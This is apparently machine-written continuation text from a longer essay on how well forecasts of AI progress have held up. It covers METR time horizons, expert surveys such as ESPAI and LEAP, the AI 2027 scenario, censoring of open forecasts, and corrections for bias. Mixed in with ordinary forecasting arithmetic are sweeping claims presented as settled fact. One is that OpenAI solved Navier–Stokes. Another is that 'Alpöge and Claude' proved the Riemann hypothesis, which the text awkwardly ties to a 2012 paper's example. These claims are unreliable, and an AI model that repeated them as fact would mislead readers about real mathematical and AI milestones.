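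In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

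The best model had therefore passed the public's forecast within weeks, and the experts' forecast could be right only if the model improved by less than a tenth in the remaining seven months. Todd, a panel member, had forecast six hours and in October thought that was on track, though he cited no newer measurement.

The experts' median is suspiciously close to the result of a simple calculation. If the time horizon starts at 1.5 hours on 20 April and doubles every seven months, METR's older estimate of the trend, it reaches 3.4 hours by the end of December. With the 89-day doubling time that METR had measured for the period after 2024, it reaches about 11 hours. Both doubling times are for tasks that AI completes half the time, so this is only a rough check. Whether or not the panelists did this calculation, the difference between the two results shows that anyone extending the trend has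 to choose which years to fit. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts often ended up halfway between the two trends.

One group did much better over a single year. These are the main results for the 421 people in Epoch AI's report:

| Measure, end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
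| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
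| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of these forecasts were easier than they look, because around the time of the survey OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. Even so, the median benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. The respondents were far more bullish than most researchers, with half expecting HLMI by 2030, yet they predicted only about half the actual revenue. They also expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did.

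### ESPAI's milestones

Most of the events in ESPAI are still in the future. In the 2016 round, the aggregate forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at translating languages by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving a truck by 2027. The essay forecast was probably a few years late, since ChatGPT could write a passable essay at the end of 2022, though how late depends on the grade required. Translation is harder to judge because AI translates some languages much better than others. Respondents to the 2023 round expected a later date for truck driving than those in 2016 did.

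The 2016 round also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01. The score is excellent, but it is almost no evidence of skill, because a forecast of 1% would have scored even better.

Only three years have passed since the 2023 forecasts. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. RE-Bench includes a task of this kind, and the best system's average score on the benchmark passed the level of human experts by the end of 2025. The milestone has probably been met early, although that average covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

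The largest error so far is in mathematics. According to Todd, respondents to the December 2024 round gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Clay problems. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than two years after the survey, about 28 years ahead of that date. Clay has yet to rule on the solution, and mathematicians are arguing about the details.

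Hardly any group expected this. The median probability that AI would solve or substantially help with a Clay Millennium Problem by 2030 was 20.4% among LEAP experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. In mid-2026, the median forecast of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though that question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

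Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, was higher than most at 40% by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says he was influenced most by Demis Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving such a problem. Mayland gave only 2% for the end of 2027 because he expected Clay's two-year waiting period to rule it out. He will score a nearly perfect 0.0004 if Clay's prize rules decide the question, and 0.96 if Clay's statements so far are enough. His view of the mathematics is the same in either case, so the score will say very little about how well he forecasts research and will mainly reflect how well he read the rules.

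### Forecasts that came too early

Driverless cars are the standard example of a technology predicted too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In late 2024 the driverless cars of Waymo, a Tesla competitor, provided only an estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. Cars can now drive themselves through a city, so the early forecasters were more wrong about how fast the technology would spread than about whether it could work.

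LEAP's experts may now be repeating the mistake. Their median forecast for 2027, which can be checked in about a year, is 7.3% of trips, 27 times the 2024 share. Mayland expects 2.2%, the share if it doubles every year. He argues that AI's abilities grow quickly but are put to use slowly, because each new city has its own regulations and companies have to build the cars.

The radiologist forecast failed in much the same way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 as a miss. Hinton's claim was mainly about reading scans, and software has become much better at that. But his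 advice assumed that reading scans was a radiologist's whole job, and following it would have left hospitals short of radiologists.

The ledger had settled only five forecasts by September 2026. Besides the one about radiologists, it marks three as misses:

- AI would write 90% of code in 2025 (Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic).
- AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 (Musk, who runs xAI).
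- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman, head of OpenAI).

Of the five predictions the site checked, only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. That is a 20% success rate, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 62%. The result is a fair check on those five claims, but it can't give a general success rate for AI forecasts because the sample is small and the site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions.

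jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong, has graded a somewhat larger collection. Of 11 predictions about 2025, eight expected too much from AI, or too much harm. One was her own and expected too little. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, was correct that no single system would manage more than four tasks from a list of hard ones. She warns of a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about next year tend to be those who expect a lot to happen. One entry gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Clay problem in 2025. That was wrong by less than a year, while the median ESPAI respondent was wrong by decades.

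Amodei's prediction is the most instructive of these because people still disagree about whether it came true. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Jessicata marks this as false "in the relevant sense", and her readers argued about whether he meant lines of code, useful code or code at his own company. Whichever he meant, the evidence that it came true by September 2025 is poor. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the head of Anthropic's coding product said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a lower figure for May 2026, over 80% of merged code. So Amodei was too early even about Anthropic, though probably by a year or so, a much smaller error than Musk's about robotaxis.

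Todd thinks this is typical of the heads of AI companies. He finds that readers would have done well to take "in six months" to mean six to 18 months. Hassabis's remark supports him, since OpenAI published its proof about 20 months later, although Hassabis said "might" and was talking about his own company. Musk's claim about AI smarter than any human fits less well. He has since said that superintelligence might come in 2025, and "next year for sure" if it didn't, so the deadline for that forecast is the end of 2026.

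At least one of these early forecasts was about a fundamental problem. In the summer of 2025, a LessWrong user called Testingthewaters gave about a 75% chance that, by 1 February 2026, a line of research on continual learning would produce a small model as good as GPT-4 that constantly updated its own weights. Reviews later in 2026 still described continual learning as an open problem, so the forecast almost certainly failed, which gives it a score of 0.56. The forecaster deserves credit for giving a probability and a date, since most people who say that continual learning is nearly solved give neither.

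### Grading a scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story about the next few years, in which AI agents speed up AI research until superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Observer reports that in February 2026 they judged that actual progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the story, and moved their dates for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. According to Todd, they later estimated the pace at 70 to 90% of the story's.

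These percentages can be converted into dates. The story began in April 2025, two years and nine months before the end of 2027. At two-thirds of its pace, the same progress would take a little over four years and finish around May 2029. At 70 to 90%, it would finish between about April 2028 and March 2029. This calculation assumes that the shortfall stays the same, but the central claim of *AI 2027* is that progress will accelerate. Based on the February grade alone, the date would have been later, but by November 2026 the group had brought its forecast forward again, to 2027, at least for a superhuman AI researcher.

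A single figure for overall pace also hides differences between the scenario's predictions. Revenue was far ahead of schedule even though capabilities were behind. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, the story in *AI 2027* will have been wrong, but this will be weaker evidence against its authors' probabilities. They added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Their April 2025 figures, recorded in jessicata's list, support this, with a median of roughly 2028 for an AI that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer. The most likely year can still be unlikely. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and no other year more than 14%, has an 85% chance of being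 wrong if they name 2027. To score the authors properly, a reader needs their full probability distribution.

### Forecasts that are still open

A forecast is censored when the event it predicts has not happened by the time of the check, so the event's date is still unknown. Censoring can make good forecasts look bad.

Suppose 100 forecasts each give a median wait of ten years for some event, with the same hazard rate every year, and all of them are perfectly calibrated. The chance that any one event happens within three years is 1 − 2^(−3/10), or 18.8%. After three years, about 19 events have happened, each at least seven years before its median date. Someone who studies only those 19 will find that the forecasters were too pessimistic every time. Counting the other 81 as well shows that the group was right, since its forecasts implied that about 19 of the 100 events would have happened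 by then.

A reader can avoid this trap by adding up the probabilities that all the forecasts, including those still open, gave for the date of the check, and comparing the total with the number of events that have happened. Here the expected number is 19. If the events are independent, chance alone would usually put the actual number between 11 and 27. If 30 had happened, that would be good evidence that the forecasts were too pessimistic, because events arriving at that rate have a median wait of just under six years. AI milestones tend to arrive together, so the range for them is wider.

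No one seems to have published this total for ESPAI's 39 tasks, so it is hard to say how much the mathematics forecast counts against the survey as a whole. With that many tasks and such wide curves, a few should be achieved decades before their median forecasts. A 28-year miss on a task chosen because it had just been achieved is weaker evidence against the survey than the same miss on a task chosen in advance.

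Censoring also helps explain why one reviewer can find that forecasters expect too little of AI while another finds that they expect too much. A forecast of 2054 can be proved too late at any time before then, if the problem is solved, but it can't be proved too early until 2054 ends. A forecast of 2025 can be proved too early as soon as 2025 ends. In 2026, any errors found in a list of distant forecasts will therefore be dates that were too late, while the errors in a list of bold short-term claims will mostly be dates that were too early, even if forecasters as a whole had no bias.

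This partly affects Todd's review, because many of its forecasts are for the end of 2026. In October, he can already count a forecast as too low if AI has passed it, but he can't count one as too high until the year ends. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may prove too high. Some of the misses are so large that it would take many such forecasts to overturn his conclusion, but the balance between low and high forecasts will probably look a little more even in January.

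In the 2022 tournament, the questions about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY had closing dates, so they would have been scored whether AI did better or worse than forecast. The Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold. If AI had not won early, in 2025, that question would still be open and missing from the results. The three benchmark scores are therefore better evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress, even though the Olympiad result is more dramatic.

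The tournament's forecasts about general AI can't be checked yet. Participants forecast when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined examiner, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives medians of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Recent progress makes 2060 look late, but this is still a guess, and the Atari requirement depends on learning from limited data, which remains one of AI's weaknesses.

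### From benchmarks to fundamental problems

Nearly all the questions with known answers in these records are about benchmark scores, revenue or products. To judge a forecast about continual learning, a reader needs to know whether accuracy on those questions carries over to that topic.

Mathematics provides the best evidence that benchmarks help predict when open problems will be solved. Todd attributes his 7% forecast for a Clay problem to two mistakes. He didn't expect AI to reach top scores on FrontierMath so soon, and he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, the month OpenAI published its proof. Someone who had forecast the benchmark correctly, and taken it seriously, would have been much closer on the open problem too. Mayland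 was unsure beforehand whether mathematics benchmarks were a useful guide. They now seem to have been, at least for problems where a computer can check the answer.

A forecaster who repeatedly underestimates progress on benchmarks probably underestimates how fast AI research moves in general, and presumably makes the same mistake when forecasting continual learning. Benchmark forecasts are the only ones that can be checked early enough to correct it.

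However, in Epoch AI's report, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still differ by decades on what those scores imply about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI's example is Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that full automation is decades away. A good record of predicting benchmark scores can't settle their argument, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

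The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so picking the most accurate ones would not have narrowed the disagreement. The result is limited because it concerns risk, the short-run questions covered climate and weapons as well as AI, and nobody yet knows which long-run views are right. The short-run scores can't be used to choose between the camps, but the forecasters who were more accurate in the short run may still prove more accurate in the long run.

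There is little evidence that forecasting skill extends to distant events. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about fairly near events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That is an impressive advantage, but 300 days is only about a sixteenth of the time until 2040.

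Forecasters who are good at one type of question aren't always good at another either. AI forecasting programs now match the best people on ordinary questions. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters expect AI to do best where data are plentiful, as in weather and sport, and to struggle where data are sparse. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but data on research breakthroughs are sparse.

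Forecasters' record on benchmarks is probably a better guide to the accuracy of their forecasts for problems that closely resemble benchmarks. Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve on LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath have probably done the same for long software tasks and unsolved mathematics, where a computer can also check the result. Their record is a much weaker guide for truthful explanation or learning a job over six months, which have no such check.

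The next group of tournament questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the domain experts, only five of whom answered, gave it 9%. The evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he affirms it, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

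## Correcting for bias and age

Forecasts about continual learning or alignment may not resolve for decades, so readers who need one now can't wait to find out whether it was right. They can instead adjust it for the forecasters' biases and for events since it was made. Critics have proposed many such adjustments, and some would move the same forecast in opposite directions by ten years or more, so it is worth checking which are supported by evidence.

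### Optimism and false precision

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own projects to finish sooner than they do, even when similar projects have run late before. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56, and fewer than a third finished by the time they predicted. They seem to have imagined the work going to plan and ignored their past delays. Observers who predicted other people's finishing times did not share this optimism.

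This bias should make researchers' forecasts too early when they predict success for a method they are developing. It is less relevant to ESPAI, where most respondents are forecasting other people's work. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) also distinguishes "grind", which needs only money and labour, from insight, which needs a new idea. People can estimate grind fairly well when they aren't doing it themselves, but an insight has no schedule to overrun. Its example of an insight that nobody could time was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude announced 14 years later.

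People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman asked people to answer factual questions with ranges they were, for example, 80% sure contained the right answer. The ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range that narrow contains the answer about 39% of the time. People did better when they gave the low and high ends separately.

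Overly narrow ranges make a forecast too certain, which is a different fault from making it too early or too late. But widening them mostly adds later dates, because a solution can't arrive before today. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a researcher gives an 80% interval of 2030 to 2040 for continual learning, or waits of about 4 and 14 years. Making the interval two and a half times as wide, on a scale where each doubling of the wait is the same distance, gives waits of about 18 months and 36 years. This moves the early end two years earlier, to 2028, and the late end 22 years later, to 2062.

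That extreme case applies to one person's interval. An average of many people's curves is already wider than most of the individual curves, because people disagree. ESPAI's 2023 forecast for HLMI rises from 20% in 2031 to 80% in 2110, so there is little reason to widen it further.

### Hope, enthusiasm and money

The "Maes-Garreau law" is the claim that people predict exciting technologies will arrive in the last years of their own lives, just in time for them to benefit. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named it after hearing that the computer scientist Pattie Maes had found this pattern in predictions about uploading minds to computers, but nobody kept her data. Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

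If the Maes-Garreau law held, older people would predict much shorter waits for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation between age and predicted wait as −0.017, practically zero, so correcting AI forecasts for age isn't justified. The law could still be true of predictions about uploading, which might save someone from death more directly than human-level AI would.

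The result is also evidence against wishful thinking more generally. AI Impacts proposed a further test of whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) has since examined this among 289 AI researchers surveyed in 2019 and reports no significant link. It also reports no significant link between researchers' forecasts and the number of years since they graduated.

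A related claim is that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. They also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet column Armstrong and Sotala had read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so some of the same people appeared in both groups. They accepted the correction, but the research organisation RAND repeated the mistaken conclusion in its 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

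Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. People working specifically on AGI chose dates 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. So the habit may be real in some groups, but it doesn't describe ESPAI, where the average predicted wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

The same dataset is the main evidence that enthusiasm biases the forecasts of people who chose the field. According to AI Impacts, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The gap was about five years among the most optimistic in each group and at least sixty years among the least optimistic. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concludes that predictions from people in the field are probably too early "by roughly decades". But the comparison uses statements made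 since 2000 by just 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers.

The gap between the groups has other possible causes. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* suggests that AGI researchers may be committing the planning fallacy, or may be close enough to the work to see what others can't yet. Enthusiasm would be a reason to move AGI researchers' dates later, while better knowledge would be a reason to move everyone else's earlier. The gap alone can't show which is the cause, and "decades" is too large a correction to base on it.

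Forecasts by company leaders raise the same difficulty, because these leaders have inside knowledge but also a commercial reason to promote their own work. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers organisation, notes that these leaders expect AGI within two to five years and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It guesses that their forecasts are perhaps a few years too early. That seems fair for capabilities, but the error can be much larger for products, as it was with Musk's robotaxi forecast.

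Incentives don't clearly affect the dates ordinary researchers forecast. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and others in their 2019 data. They estimated that academics expected a wait about 19% longer, but the margin of error runs from 16% shorter to 69% longer, so they could have missed a sizeable difference. In Field and colleagues' interviews, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. People who have left the companies keep much of the knowledge and lose some of the incentive, so their forecasts would make a useful comparison, but only four of the 25 interviewees had left one.

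People sometimes treat companies' spending on data centres as better evidence than their words. The RAND review rates spending a robust signal, but warns that the biggest spenders also make the boldest forecasts, so the spending doesn't independently confirm the forecasts. A company may also spend because it fears falling behind a competitor.

### The revision test

The last bias on the list makes predicted dates too late. When progress is fast, forecasters may revise their forecasts in the right direction but by too little each time. A reader can look for this before the event happens, because slow revision leaves a pattern in a forecaster's successive answers.

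Suppose a forecaster gives continual learning a 30% chance by the end of 2031. She thinks there is a 40% chance of a major result next year, after which she would say 45%, and that without one she would say 20%. Her expected answer next year is 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 20, which is 30%, the same as today's. This has to hold for any coherent forecaster:

today's probability = average of next year's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is

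A forecaster who expects to say 40% next year whatever happens should say 40% now. If her probabilities keep rising each time she revises them, she was probably too slow to take in the earlier evidence.

The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed deadline, not to the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. If the hazard rate is constant and a problem has an even chance of being solved within 20 years, that year moves one year later for every year without a solution, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The probability of a solution by the original deadline also usually falls slightly in a year without one, from 50% to about 48% in this example, because each year there is a small chance that a solution raises it to 100%.

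Applying the test to ESPAI therefore requires choosing a single deadline, here 2047. Linear interpolation between the published points gives a probability of HLMI by then of about 34% in the 2016 round and 33% in the 2022 round. The 2023 round gave 50%, and the 2024 round somewhat more. The forecast barely moved for six years and then rose twice. If rises and falls are equally likely, two rises in a row happen a quarter of the time, so this is very weak evidence of slow revision.

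Two other problems weaken the inference. The respondents changed between rounds, and so did the rules about whose answers counted, most of all in 2024. Real news can also move sound forecasts in the same direction several times. Thousands of researchers raised their probabilities after ChatGPT came out, but they were all reacting to the same few events, so their revisions aren't thousands of separate tests.

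### People who answered twice

Surveying the same people again avoids the problem of changed samples. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents from ESPAI's first round. 84 replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. As a group, these 49 gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second.

About three years of that shift could come from the passage of time. The other eleven suggest that the group had become less optimistic, just before later surveys moved sharply the other way. But the change was not statistically significant, and with 49 people split between two question formats, a few people changing their minds could have produced it. The result is too uncertain to support any correction.

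Zhang and colleagues also surveyed new people in 2019, whose forecast date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 round analysed by the same method. The new respondents had an easier target, machines that outperform the median worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks, so the similar dates may mean they were slightly less optimistic. Yet they gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 narrower milestones, even though the 2019 question required someone to have achieved the milestone publicly and the 2016 question asked only whether it was feasible. For an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, they gave 2034, compared with the 2016 group's 2059.

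Researchers were clearly slow to revise their forecasts for one milestone, beating professional testers at all Atari games. The 2016 respondents gave an even chance that AI would do this by late 2033. The 2019 respondents moved the date to 2024, and about six months after their survey, in March 2020, DeepMind announced a system that met the human benchmark. Across all the milestones, though, the 2016 forecasts implied that about four would be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were. Chance could easily explain that gap, but it doesn't support the idea that researchers always predicted dates that were too late. The benchmark forecasts made since 2022 are stronger evidence that researchers expected progress to be too slow.

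LEAP has the largest matched group. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question they had first answered nine months earlier. It was about how important AI would be by 2040, and had nothing to do with the date of AGI. They spread their probability over a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average expected level for each group, with the public for comparison:

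| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The institute found that 74% of the 264 people stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more. That is about 40 people moving up and 29 moving down, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five.

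The superforecasters ended up almost exactly where the experts had started. If this kept happening in later waves, a reader could predict the superforecasters' next answer from the experts' current one, which would be strong evidence that the superforecasters revise slowly. So far it has happened once, over nine months with enough real news about AI to explain the change.

### Bringing an old survey up to date

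The 2024 ESPAI gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, which was 18 years away at the time. Its results came out 21 months after the survey. A reader at the end of 2026 should first use the year 2042 rather than the 18-year figure, because only 16 years are left.

The next step is to remove the probability that respondents gave to the years since they answered, because HLMI did not arrive in 2025 or 2026. The 2023 round gave it a 10% chance by 2027, so the 2024 respondents probably put 5 to 10% on HLMI by the end of 2026. Removing that share lowers the chance of HLMI by 2042 from 50% to 47% (45/95) or 44% (40/90). If the chance rises by about one percentage point a year around then, it reaches 50% between 2044 and 2047.

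The reader then has to allow for what has happened since the survey, above all the apparent solution of at least one Clay problem and the faster growth in METR's time horizon. The question is how many times more likely these events were in a world where HLMI arrives by 2042 than in one where it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by that ratio gives the new probability. Starting from 46%:

| Times more likely | Chance of HLMI by 2042 |
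|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 46% |
| 1.5 | 56% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 4 | 77% |

No survey provides this ratio. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between a researcher's milestone dates and their HLMI date, so researchers don't seem to treat one as a guide to the other. A ratio far above 2 is hard to defend, because HLMI includes physical work, and a mathematical proof provides almost no evidence about robots. Ratios from 1 to 2 put the date for an even chance between the late 2030s and the mid-2040s. The quiet years and the news shift the estimate in opposite directions by similar amounts, so 2042 is still a reasonable middle.

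Newer forecasts are a useful check, but they disagree. The LEAP experts' answers from spring 2026 imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, while Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that all white-collar work would be automated before 2028. The difference between these two groups, which answered in the same year, is far larger than any effect of two years' ageing on the ESPAI date.

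Metaculus is the easiest source to follow over time because its forecasts change daily. According to the RAND review, its median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Most of that fall came before 2025, when Grace and colleagues recorded a median of 2031. The Metaculus median for an easier target, "weakly general AI", also moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, reaching August 2028.

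The date could have moved later without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. At a constant hazard rate, eleven months without a solution would make it eleven months later. Forecasters may also doubt that anyone will test a system against the exact requirements. The 2019 respondents expected AI to beat the best human players in an annual *Angry Birds* competition by late 2022. Zhang and colleagues note that it hadn't, possibly because no large company had tried.

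### Judgement and trend lines

A reader can also set the old survey aside and extend a trend. For example, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The RAND review lists as advantages that the data are observable and that several separate trends can be checked against each other. The main weakness is that the method assumes the trend will continue, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

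In late 2025, the best model had a METR time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning it could complete software tasks of that length half the time. Reaching 40 hours would take three more doublings. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, that would happen in August 2027, and at the doubling time of 89 days measured since 2024, in August 2026. Nobody can check whether the faster trend held, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

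Even with a perfect forecast of this trend, forecasters would still have to judge what it implies about each research problem, which is harder. A system that completes week-long programming projects hasn't necessarily learned anything from last week's project, so the trend is only indirect evidence about continual learning. It is much better evidence about long tasks because it measures them.

Forecasts based on computing power also depend on judgement. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, estimated when AI developers would be able to afford as much computation as a human brain performs, and put AGI at around 2050. Updated versions give about 2030. The RAND review points out that estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of ten or more, and that modest changes to this input can move the forecast by decades.

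Forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and these models have all moved earlier. The review rates the direction of that movement as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. It is right about specific dates, but its rating of the direction looks generous, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers read the same news and often each other's forecasts. The review itself warns that this can produce shared errors.

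The trend is a sensible starting point for a quantity with several years of data, such as next year's time horizon. Forecasters should give a reason for departing from it, since the LEAP panel's forecasts have mostly been too low when they departed from the trend. Forecasters can rely only on judgement for a problem with no measured trend, such as truthful explanation.

### When AI does the research

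Every trend so far comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. The argument for earlier dates is that this period is ending. If AI systems do more of AI research, results will come sooner and lead to better systems, which will do still more of the research. A forecast that assumes today's pace would then be too late, especially for distant dates.

The work that AI can't speed up limits how much faster research can get. Suppose 60% of the time spent on a problem goes on coding and analysis and 40% on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the problem takes 6% + 40% = 46% of the original time, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the speed-up would be only 2.5 times. Continual learning may be especially hard to speed up, because testing whether a system learns a job over six months could take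 six months however clever the researchers are.

Around the time of GPT-5's release, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress was measured in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

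The participants also said how certain test results would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement would disappear. If AI beat people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, their forecasts would change little, because many already expected it. With 18 participants, these figures are only suggestive, but they are a reason to watch for AI outperforming researchers on month-long projects.

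They also give a rough idea of the size of the correction. The hypothetical forecaster from the first section gave continual learning a 30% chance within five years. If research went three times as fast for two of those years, the five years would contain nine years' worth of work, and the chance would be 1 − 0.7^(9/5), or 47%. Giving this speedup a 20% probability raises the overall forecast from 30% to about 33%, and giving it an 8% probability raises the forecast to about 31%. To justify a much larger correction, you would have to believe that the acceleration is likely or has already begun.

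Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In February, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", and Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its merged code in May. If the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimated applied to continual learning for the next five years, the 30% chance of solving it in that time would rise to about 45%.

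This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of it comes from companies describing their own work, and the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast research advances. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. The RAND review cites a randomized trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

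The RAND review also objects that greater automation may only keep progress going at its present rate. If each advance takes more work than the last, AI systems could do most of the research without progress speeding up. The factor of 1.7 partly answers this objection because it estimates actual progress, but it relies heavily on one new measurement of one company. Until outsiders can repeat that measurement, the 45% is better treated as one scenario than as the corrected forecast.

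### Measured corrections and guesses

| Correction | Effect on the date | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Removing years that have passed without a solution | Later | Arithmetic, if the forecaster's curve is known |
| Widening one person's interval | Mostly adds later dates | Measured on factual questions, but the size is a guess for AI |
| Planning fallacy | Later | Measured for people's own projects, but a guess for unsolved problems |
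| Forecaster's own lifetime | None | Measured, and close to zero |
| Enthusiasm for the field | Later | A measured gap between small groups, with an unknown cause |
| Commercial incentive | Later | Some well-known misses, but the size is a guess |
| Slow revision | Earlier | Measured on benchmarks since 2022, but a guess for fundamental problems |
| AI speeding up AI research | Earlier | A guess, with early evidence from a few companies |

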